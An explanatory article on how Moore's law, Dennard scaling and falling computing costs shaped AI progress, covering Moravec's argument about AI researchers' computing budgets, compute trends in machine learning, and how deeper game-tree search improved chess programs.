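# Moore's Law and AI Progress in the 1990s and 2000s

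## Moore's law and the growth of computer speed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. For several decades, computers became faster and cheaper along with their chips. Between about 1990 and 2010, the machines available to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers became roughly a thousand times faster or more, and methods that had been too slow to use began to work in games, speech recognition, translation, vision and robotics. Researchers still disagree about how much of this progress came from hardware and how much from better ideas and larger collections of data. Any answer depends on how much faster computers became, and estimates of that vary a good deal with what one measures.

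### What Moore claimed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) started from manufacturing cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, because a single piece of silicon and a single package carry more of them. Past a certain point, more of the chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, bringing it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964.

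A decade later the forecast had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source to judge whether it could continue. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together explain a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, which left less of the surface to insulation and wiring. Moore thought this last source was nearly exhausted and could add at most another factor of four. Further growth would then have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

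Many accounts give the doubling period as 18 months. Even *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) attributes that number to Moore, although neither of Moore's papers contains it. Historians usually trace it to David House, an Intel executive who was forecasting chip performance rather than component counts.

The choice of interval matters more than it may seem to. If a quantity starts at P₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it has reached

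P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d)

Over 20 years the three intervals give these results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 1,048,576-fold | 100% |
| 18 months | 13.3 | about 10,300-fold | 59% |
| 24 months | 10 | 1,024-fold | 41% |

Someone who takes Moore's law to mean 18 months instead of 24 therefore credits the same two decades with ten times as much hardware.

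### Why a count of components is not a speed

A chip's component count also does not measure its speed. Designers can use extra transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a modern chip, for memory, graphics or a second processor, which may not make a given program run faster. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares an Intel processor from 2004 with one from 2014. The later chip has about 1.4 billion transistors, roughly eleven times the earlier chip's 125 million, but its clock is only marginally faster.

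A processor's clock is the signal that paces its work. A common measure of speed is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Nordhaus defines it as the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, divided again by a million. A processor with a 100-megahertz clock (100 million cycles a second) that needs two cycles per instruction runs at 50 MIPS. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, is rated at one MIPS by convention. The measure is rough because an instruction on one machine may do more work than an instruction on another.

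Researchers in scientific computing, and later in AI, count floating-point operations (FLOP) instead. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. Total FLOP measures the work in a task such as training a model, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Buyers care about price-performance, which is the speed that a fixed sum of money buys.

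### Dennard scaling

What linked Moore's component counts to speed, for about thirty years, was a property of the transistor that engineers at IBM worked out. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, asked what happens when a designer divides every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ, divides the voltages by κ as well, and raises the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by the same factor. The consequences follow one from another:

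1. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and the device behaves as before.
2. The current falls by κ. So does the capacitance, the amount of charge that the circuit must move for each volt, because the area shrinks by κ² while the insulating layer becomes κ times thinner.
3. The time to switch is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it falls by κ. Smaller transistors are faster.
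4. The power that each circuit uses is voltage times current, and falls by κ².
5. The area of each circuit also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre does not change.

To test the scaling rules, the IBM group built transistors in two sizes that differed by a factor of five (κ = 5). After the group rescaled current and voltage by five, the measured curves for the two sizes were nearly the same.

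The scaling factor κ was about 1.4 for a typical step from one generation of chips to the next, according to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the American National Research Council. Each generation thus offered twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

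Clock rates rose faster than Dennard's rules provided for, doubling with each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. Designers achieved this by splitting each instruction into ever shorter stages, as on an assembly line, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. The faster chips also produced more heat: Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that power density rose 30-fold, mainly because of such performance tuning, whereas Dennard's rules would have kept it constant.

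### How fast computers improved from 1985 to 2010

The National Research Council found that the speed of a single processor on standard test programs grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004. *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* (Preshing on Programming, 2012) gives a 28-fold rise between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, and then a threefold rise from early 2004 to mid-2010, or about 19% a year. If speed grew by 50% a year from 1985 to 2004 and then tripled, it rose 6,000- to 7,000-fold over the 25 years. This estimate combines two sets of tests and is accurate only to the order of magnitude.

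Storage improved even more. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that the price of main memory fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, with a marked slowdown after 2010. According to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, much of this history rests on the cheapest retail listings that John C. McCallum, a retired professor, collected. It therefore shows the lowest prices available, not what a laboratory typically paid. For hard disks, Boing Boing (2011) reprinted benchmarks by the telecommunications writer David Isenberg, in which a gigabyte cost $10,000 in 1990, $10 in 2000 and ten cents in 2010. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* finds a similar but slower trend, with disk prices falling tenfold every 4.6 years between 1985 and 2015.

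Nordhaus measured price-performance directly, as the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard bundle of computations. This cost fell by 74.3% a year in the decade from 1985 and by 60.8% a year from 1995. These rates are logarithmic, so 74.3% means that the cost dropped by slightly more than half each year.

| Measure | Period | Improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-processor speed | 1996–2004 | 28-fold | 20 months |
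| Single-processor speed | 2004–2010 | 3-fold | 4 years |
| Memory per dollar | 1957–2020 | 10-fold every 5 years | 18 months |
| Disk space per dollar | 1990–2000 | 1,000-fold | 12 months |
| Disk space per dollar | 2000–2010 | 100-fold | 18 months |
| Computation per dollar | 1985–1995 | about 1,700-fold | 11 months |
| Computation per dollar | 1995–2006 | about 800-fold | 14 months |

Price-performance grew faster than component counts because speed and price also improved for reasons other than density. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample for 2000–2006 had a clock about 220 times as fast as the median machine of the 1980s, but about 5,600 times as much computing power. The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose similarly, from 59.7 billion FLOP per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, a 4,700-fold gain, though Nordhaus suspects that builders had tuned these machines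 to score well on the test used to measure them.

Other economists found slower progress. One study that Nordhaus cites found that the quality-adjusted price of personal computers fell by 38% a year in the 1990s, while Nordhaus's own series gives 57.5% for 1990–2002. Over 20 years those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 40. Part of the gap arises because the study measured the price of whole computers, while Nordhaus measured the cost of computation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer around it $809, and the disk drive, case and software in that price did not become cheaper as quickly as computation did. The cost of computation is more relevant to AI, where the question is how many operations a budget buys, but a laboratory still had to pay for the rest of the machine.

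### Why clock rates stopped rising

According to the hardware site AnandTech, Intel was still talking about 10-gigahertz processors in spring 2002. By early 2004, Intel described 2005 to 2010 in its presentations as the era of chips with several processors.

Leakage current eventually limited how far designers could lower voltages. A transistor turns off when the voltage on its control terminal drops below a threshold, but never completely, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold. While thresholds stood near 800 millivolts, leakage was negligible, and designers could lower all the voltages together, as Dennard's rules require. By the early 2000s, on chips with features of 130 to 90 nanometres, leakage had become a noticeable part of power consumption, and voltages more or less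 stopped falling. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that the relationship between threshold voltage and leakage does not scale, because it depends on temperature rather than size.

The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules it falls by a factor of κ³ with each generation, but if the voltage stays fixed it falls only by κ. A new generation with κ² times as many transistors, each switching κ times as often, then gives off κ² times as much heat from the same area, or about double. That increase would have pushed chips past the practical limit of air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts. In October 2003, the engineering magazine ACM Queue already put Intel's Pentium 4 at about 75 watts and its Itanium 2 well above 100.

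Designers had also run out of easy ways to make a single processor faster. Adjusted for differences in manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as Intel's i486 of 1989 but consumed 23 times the power. Two simpler processors, or cores, running more slowly can do the same work with less energy, and from the mid-2000s manufacturers used the still-growing supply of transistors to add cores. Better design and larger on-chip memories continued to make single programs a little faster. Preshing on Programming lists a 2.9-gigahertz Pentium from 2011 that was almost four times as fast as a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 from 2004.

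Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated in the 1960s, limits the speedup. If a fraction s of a program must run one step at a time, then n cores speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). If s is one tenth, eight cores speed the program up by a factor of 4.7, and no number of cores can speed it up by more than a factor of ten.

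Graphics processors (GPUs) make the same trade-off to a much greater degree. Manufacturers developed them to draw images for computer games, which requires applying the same short calculation to many points at once, so a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few elaborate cores. Around 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker, released tools that let programmers use GPUs for general calculation. GPUs are slow at running programs with many branching decisions but very fast at multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the computation in training neural networks. After 2004, therefore, how much a field gained from new hardware depended heavily on whether its methods ran in parallel.

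### AI around 1990

In 1990 few people in AI were thinking about this. The commercial hope of the 1980s had been the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which engineers write after interviewing human specialists. The best-known, XCON, checked and completed customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Companies bought costly workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. That market collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same software for much less money. The expert systems also disappointed many buyers, because they failed on cases the rules did not cover and every change in the business meant more rules to write and reconcile.

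Funding also fell. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build intelligent computers, ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main goals. Many researchers stopped calling their work AI. Low budgets are one reason researchers had seen little of the growth in computer speed by then.

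An expert system gains little from a faster machine because it is limited by the knowledge in its rules. Search and learning methods can use more computation to get better results. Search methods look ahead. A chess program, for example, tries possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then scores the resulting positions and picks the most promising line. Learning methods adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, such as speech recordings with their transcripts. Search does most of its computation when making a decision, while learning does most of it during training. A chess program therefore looks further ahead as soon as it runs on a faster machine, with no change to its code. For a speech recognizer to make fewer errors, its developers have to use the added speed to train on more recordings or run a larger model.

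## How much computing power AI researchers had

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI researchers got almost nothing from the growth in computer speed between 1960 and 1990. He estimated that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful in that period, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credited this growth for the programs that began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles in the 1990s, often using ideas that other researchers had abandoned long before.

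The factor of 100,000 agrees with the doubling times Moravec gives for computers in general. The doubling time was two years until 1980, which gives a factor of about 1,000 over two decades, and 18 months in the 1980s, which gives another factor of 100.

### How shrinking budgets absorbed the gains

According to Moravec, the price of the computers AI researchers used fell about as fast as computing speed per dollar rose, so the speed of their computers hardly changed.

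The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Early reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept paying for medium-sized machines in case AI succeeded. Military support dropped sharply around the end of the Vietnam War, and the laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10 computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Funding recovered a little in the early 1980s, but many more groups were sharing it. In *Power and Presence*, a draft book chapter, Moravec (1998) puts the typical budget for one machine at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

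| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

These prices are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), for example, Moravec wrote that the standard PDP-10 model, the KA, had cost about half a million dollars when new.

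The process ended when a 1-MIPS computer cost about $1,000. Every researcher could now have one, and there was little reason to buy anything cheaper. Prices then levelled off, and further improvements in price-performance made machines faster.

Moravec also blamed habit. The largest scientific computers of 1978 ran about 100 times as fast as a KA and cost around $10 million. Physicists and chemists used them heavily, while AI researchers, in Moravec's view, worked on weaker machines than they had to. They worried that admitting a shortage of computing power would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. Some believed there was no shortage. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, replied to an early version of the argument. McCarthy thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence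 if programmed well enough, and doubted that even a billion times more processing power would guarantee it with the ideas then current. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy's joking estimate that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

A few applications still had access to powerful computers during the stall. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, a practice that led to IBM's Deep Blue. Moravec believed that oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had regular access to the largest computers because the work was worth the cost, but much of that work was secret.

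### Checking the 1-MIPS figure

A reader who programmed in Lisp remembers something similar in a comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023). In this reader's opinion, computers became cheaper but not faster in the decade between the KL-10, a late and fast model of the PDP-10, and workstations built on Motorola's 68020 chip, such as the Sun-3 in Moravec's list. The reader says the 68020 only brought Lisp back to the speed of the KL-10. The reader also considers one MIPS a gross overestimate for the VAX, so computers may even have become slower in the early 1980s.

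However, the figure leaves out the gain from no longer sharing a computer. A PDP-10 served many people at once. The MIT Lab for Computer Science (1975) listed three of them in a brochure, along with several smaller machines, and its members reached them through shared terminals. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of a machine's power. Writing in a high-level language instead of hand-tuned machine instructions made a program another ten times slower, and running it through an interpreter could slow it tenfold again. Because a private Sun-3 was not shared, a researcher who moved to one from a busy PDP-10 went from perhaps 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS, although the two computers were about equally fast.

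Moravec's numbers for the 1990s vary with the kind of machine:

| Date | MIPS | Kind of machine | Where Moravec gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of the 1980s | 10 | widely available computers | 1998 article |
| 1990 | 1 | low-end personal computers | 1998 article |
| 1993 | 10 | personal computers | draft chapter |
| 1994 | 30 | computers for AI and robotics programs | 1998 article |
| 1995 | 30 | personal computers | draft chapter |
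| Mid-1990s | 100 | expensive workstations | 2004 retrospective |
| 1997 | over 100 | personal computers | draft chapter |
| 1998 | 500 | computers for AI and robotics programs | 1998 article |

If computing power had doubled every year from 1 MIPS in 1990, it would have reached 16 MIPS in 1994 and 256 in 1998, about half the article's figures for those years. It would have reached 1,024 MIPS in 2000, which matches the 1,000 MIPS in *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later slide. Moravec also gives a figure of 10 MIPS for widely available computers at the close of the 1980s. From that starting point, computing power doubled about every 17 months until 1998. On that measure, the thaw began some years before 1990 and was less abrupt. The sharp bend in Moravec's curve comes partly from using the cheapest computer on sale for 1990 and a good one for 1998.

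If a laboratory's budget per machine had stopped falling, the computing power of its machines could still plausibly have doubled every year. Nordhaus found that the cost of computation halved at close to that rate in those years.

### The median machine or the largest one

Soon after the article appeared, the economist Robin Hanson asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) whether Moravec meant the median researcher's computer or the largest one that any AI researcher could use. If progress depends on the median machine, Hanson argued, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else, and he asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depends on the largest machine, it does not matter that most people had 1 MIPS, and Moravec needed to give evidence about the maximum between 1960 and 1990. Hanson recalled that some AI researchers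 had used Connection Machines, a kind of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

Moravec answered that the maximum computing power had been low too, outside the exceptional fields. All the money spent on AI over several decades would not have paid for a serious supercomputer and its upkeep. Most of the few that existed were at the national laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which broke codes. Even the chess programmers only borrowed Control Data and Cray computers that were being tested before shipment to the weapons laboratories.

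### Why special machines did not fill the gap

Researchers who cannot afford the fastest general-purpose computers can try to build cheaper ones designed for their own work. The Lisp machines of the 1980s were built this way for Lisp programmers. Lisp programs constantly check the type of their data, so engineers at MIT, and later at companies such as Symbolics, designed processors that did these checks in hardware during the calculation. Each programmer also had a machine to themselves. These changes recovered much of the speed lost to Lisp and time-sharing, but they did not give AI programs hundreds of times more power, and ordinary workstations soon caught up. In *ARPA and SCI*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes reading magazines of the period and trying out a Lisp machine's operating system, and becoming steadily more impressed by the software tools and less impressed by the AI algorithms.

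Robotics groups tried to build cheap supercomputers for vision. According to Moravec, it usually took about five years to get the hardware and its compilers working well enough to use, and by then a general-purpose computer offered the same power for less money. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they become ten times faster in five years, so a special-purpose machine has to start with more than a tenfold advantage to be worth finishing. If they double every year, the advantage has to be more than 32-fold.

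The Connection Machine was the largest of these efforts. Danny Hillis designed it at MIT, the company Thinking Machines sold it, and DARPA supported it through Strategic Computing, a programme that ran from 1983 to 1993. The second model, the CM-2, had thousands of very simple processors in a grid. It worked well when each processor mostly needed data from its neighbours, as in simulations of physical materials. Several AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 processors.

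Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 and tried about six ways of running a robot mapping program on a CM-2. The program combined the robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. The readings formed one grid and the map another, and the program had to keep lining them up in different ways, which meant sending data long distances between processors. Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine. His Sparc-2 workstation delivered 20, so two Sparc-2s would have done the same work for far less money and with ordinary programming. Moravec told Hanson that other AI users had similar trouble and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. The CM-2's successor, the CM-5, had a more flexible network, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars.

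Networks of workstations were a better source of extra power. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen of them for weeks over holidays. Nobody could control a robot this way every day, because colleagues complained when their computers slowed down.

Existing expert systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Drawing on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, Branwen concludes that the parallel hardware arrived but the expert systems did not scale up to use it. More powerful hardware would therefore have made little difference to expert systems.

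### Fewer researchers with larger computers

Moravec conceded that pooling equipment would have helped in principle. Giving the computers of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied the computing power of each remaining site by 100. With power doubling every year, that is a lead of about seven years. But Moravec expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still help, because a tenth of the money spent on a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much, a lead of more than three years.

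Pressed on the point, Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought "computer power is the pacing factor for AI" under existing conditions. On 28 March 1998, ten days into the exchange, Moravec turned this intuition into a small model. It makes these assumptions:

1. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support.
2. In year 1 the workstation delivers 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain.
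3. In any one year, computing power is proportional to the money spent on it.
4. The price of computing power halves every year.

The goal is a million times the starting computing power, or about 20 doublings. If each researcher has m times the baseline computer budget, the hardware is ready in about year 20 − log₂ m. Moravec worked out four cases. The last column below is the number of researchers times the number of years they have.

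| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Year the hardware is ready | Researcher-years available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

Moravec pooled only the money for computers. If the salaries of the dismissed researchers had gone into hardware as well, the dates would be up to a year earlier.

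Dismissing 99% of the field thus gains six years of hardware progress, but the ten remaining researchers would have to make every necessary discovery in less than a hundredth of the working time. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought of AI research as trial and error, like the evolution of nervous systems. Many of the useful steps come from luck, which depends "on having enough lottery tickets". Success in year 14 would also have limited value at first, since few customers would pay $10 million a year to run the result.

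Hanson called this the start of a model. It gives the date when the hardware is ready but has no term for the speed of research. Hanson wanted to add what economists call a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the MIPS of their machines. With that formula and an estimate of how many successful trials AI requires, one could calculate the best way to spend the money.

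In a simple version of the model, the best staff size depends on how much research AI requires. Suppose AI takes D researcher-years of trial and error, so that N researchers need D/N years, and they can do the work before the final hardware is ready. AI arrives when both the research and the hardware are done. If D is 20,000, a staff of 1,000 finishes in year 20, just as the hardware arrives, and halving the staff delays success to year 40. If D is 2,000, the same 1,000 people finish in two years and then wait 18 more for a fast enough computer, while about 120 researchers with computers eight times as large would be done in year 17. Ten researchers are the best of the four choices only if D is less than 170. Neither Hanson nor Moravec had an estimate of D, so the model could not be used to determine whether AI had divided its money among too many researchers.

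This version also leaves out the effect that interested Moravec most, that a faster computer makes each trial quicker and more informative. Hanson noted another oddity, that if researchers did not get in one another's way as their numbers grew, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

### Training compute before and after 2010

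Later estimates of training compute help with Hanson's question about the maximum, because they cover prominent systems rather than typical ones. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems, chosen for advances in performance, citations, historical importance or notable use. Only 19 of the systems in its analysis date from before 2010. A line fitted through these 19 rises from about 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to 200 trillion FLOP by 2010, doubling every 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29 months).

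At that rate, training compute would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, when, according to Moravec, AI stood still. OpenAI's earlier analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also found rapid growth, with compute doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012, or about 33,000-fold over Moravec's three decades. It concluded that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on the compute that learning systems used.

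The conflict with Moravec is smaller than it looks, because training compute is speed multiplied by running time. A 1-MIPS computer carries out about 40,000 times as many instructions in a month as in a minute. A researcher with a private workstation can let it run for a month, which few people could do on a shared machine costing a million dollars. Cheaper computers could therefore raise training compute a great deal without being any faster. Moravec mentions a theorem-proving program, EQP, that ran for five weeks in 1996 on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years. At 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years, which is slow but conceivable. The stall was most severe in robotics, Moravec's own field, because a robot must interpret a camera image before it hits something and can't make up for a slow computer by running it longer.

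The two measures also cover different programs. Expert systems and other hand-written programs have no training compute, so these datasets omit most of the AI of the 1970s and 1980s. They also omit most commercial and secret work, since Sevilla and colleagues relied on academic publications.

Nineteen systems over 58 years are too few to show whether growth paused in the middle, but a complete standstill is hard to reconcile with the overall increase. The fitted line rises almost 7-billion-fold, and even yearly doubling from 1990 to 2010 would account for only a factor of a million. That leaves a factor of several thousand before 1990, though some of that growth came in the 1950s. The evidence is consistent with the typical program having only 1 MIPS while a few prominent learning systems used far more total computation.

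Sevilla and colleagues found that the trend changed around 2010, when training compute began to double about every six months. The growth rate changed without a visible jump in compute, and their result is almost the same if they date the change to 2012. They prefer 2010 because researchers were by then commonly training large models on GPUs. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared. Their training compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend and doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this group to the budgets of large companies, but they first picked out its members by eye.

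Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an expanded version of the dataset, now puts the growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, which means doubling every five to six months. The expanded dataset covers over 3,500 models. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. Hardware improved much more slowly, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Moravec, by contrast, described shrinking budgets from 1960 to 1990.

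## Searching game trees

Chess programmers could borrow fast computers even in decades when most AI researchers could not. Tournament results measured how well each program played, and its developers knew how many positions it examined each second. Their records show how much a given increase in speed improved play.

### Minimax search and alpha-beta pruning

Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, traces the basic design of modern chess programs to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who outlined it in 1949. Such a program chooses its move by minimax search:

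1. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on down to a fixed depth. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply.
2. An evaluation function scores each position at the bottom of this tree from the computer's point of view, usually in units of one pawn.
3. The program carries the scores back up. Where the opponent is to move, a position takes the lowest score among those that can follow it, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the computer. Where the computer is to move, it takes the highest.
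4. The computer plays the move with the highest resulting score.

Suppose the computer has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Computer's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +6 | +1 | −2 |

Move C could lead to the best position in the table, but the opponent would choose the first reply and leave the computer two pawns down, so the computer plays A.

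Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Scoring all the replies to A shows that A guarantees +1. The first reply to B gives 0, so B cannot be worth more than 0, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way, so the program scores five positions instead of nine. Hsu's example is a move that leaves the queen open to capture. Once the program has found that the capture works, it does not need to check whether the opponent has an even better reply.

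In a deeper tree, this reasoning applies to both players. The program tracks alpha, the score the computer can already guarantee, and beta, the lowest score to which the opponent can already limit the computer. If alpha reaches beta while the program is examining a position, good play will never lead to that position, so the program skips its remaining moves.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with C, then tried B and A, and had examined the opponent's weakest replies first, it would have scored all nine positions.

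With b moves available in each position, a search to depth d scores b^d positions without pruning. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2), or exactly 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. For chess, with b near 35, the numbers are:

| Depth in plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
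| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 3.7 billion |

With good ordering, a program can therefore search about twice as deep in the same time.

### What a faster computer adds

Each extra ply multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about √b, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position. For chess, this is √35, or 5.9. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives 38 moves in a typical position and a factor of six. A computer ten times faster can search log 10 / log 5.9 = 1.3 plies deeper in the same time, and one a thousand times faster can search 3.9 plies deeper. While single processors got 50% faster each year, a chess program gained one ply about every 4.4 years from hardware alone.

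Searching deeper makes up for a crude evaluation function. A function that mostly counts pieces does not detect that a bishop is trapped and will be captured three moves later. A deeper search reaches the position after the capture, where counting pieces is enough to show the loss.

Searching to a fixed depth also causes a typical error, the horizon effect. If the search stops just after the computer has captured a knight, the program counts the knight as won, even if the opponent can recapture on the next move. From the 1970s, programs dealt with this by using quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth but follows only captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet. According to Hsu, an early measurement found that a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search examines two to four times as many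 positions, while searching four more plies can mean examining a thousand times as many, so adding quiescence search improved play as much as using a computer several hundred times faster.

*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists several of the many smaller savings in computation that programmers found. Iterative deepening searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses each result to order the moves better for the next search. Transposition tables store positions that the program has already searched, so it does not search them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. These tables need memory, so chess programs improved with cheaper memory as well as with faster processors.

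### Belle and the value of depth

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a chess machine with special circuits for generating moves. It searched about eight plies, and in the early 1980s it became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey, describes Belle's convincing win in a championship playoff as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. The survey also describes how a faster computer changed the design of a rival program, Blitz. Blitz originally discarded unpromising moves early to save time, at the risk of missing a good one. On a Cray supercomputer it had time to examine them all, and as Cray Blitz it won the world computer championship in 1983.

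Ken Thompson measured the value of depth by playing Belle against copies of itself that searched to different depths. The results are easiest to read as Elo ratings, the scale on which chess players measure strength. A player rated D points above an opponent should score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%. An average tournament player is rated around 1500, a US master 2200 and a typical grandmaster 2500 or more.

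In one series of twenty-game matches, the three-ply version of Belle scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the rating formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 rating points in the first match and 170 in the second. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, since each match had only twenty games.

*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) summarizes Ken Thompson's results as about 200 points per ply, or close to 100 per doubling of speed. These two rules do not quite agree if each extra ply takes six times as much computation. The Deep Blue team also used a third rule when planning its hardware, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes this rule from Tan's extended abstract, *Deep Blue*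 (1995).

| Rule | Points per doubling | Points per ply | Points per tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points per ply | 77 | 200 | 257 |
| 100 points per doubling | 100 | 258 | 332 |
| 200 points per tenfold speed | 60 | 156 | 200 |

An earlier program, Chess 4.5, provides a check on these rules because it ran on two machines. It played more than 200 rating points better on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual computer. A regression over six decades of chess programs gives 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power. By all of these estimates, a steady rise in rating requires exponential growth in speed, which Moore's law and falling prices provided.

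Belle's gains shrank when it searched beyond eight plies, which suggested that faster hardware would soon stop helping. The faster machines of the late 1980s did not show these diminishing returns, and Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for its speed. Hsu and colleagues could only guess why. Ken Thompson may not have tuned Belle for deeper searches, which may require different chess knowledge. The newer programs also searched selectively, which had not worked well on slow computers.

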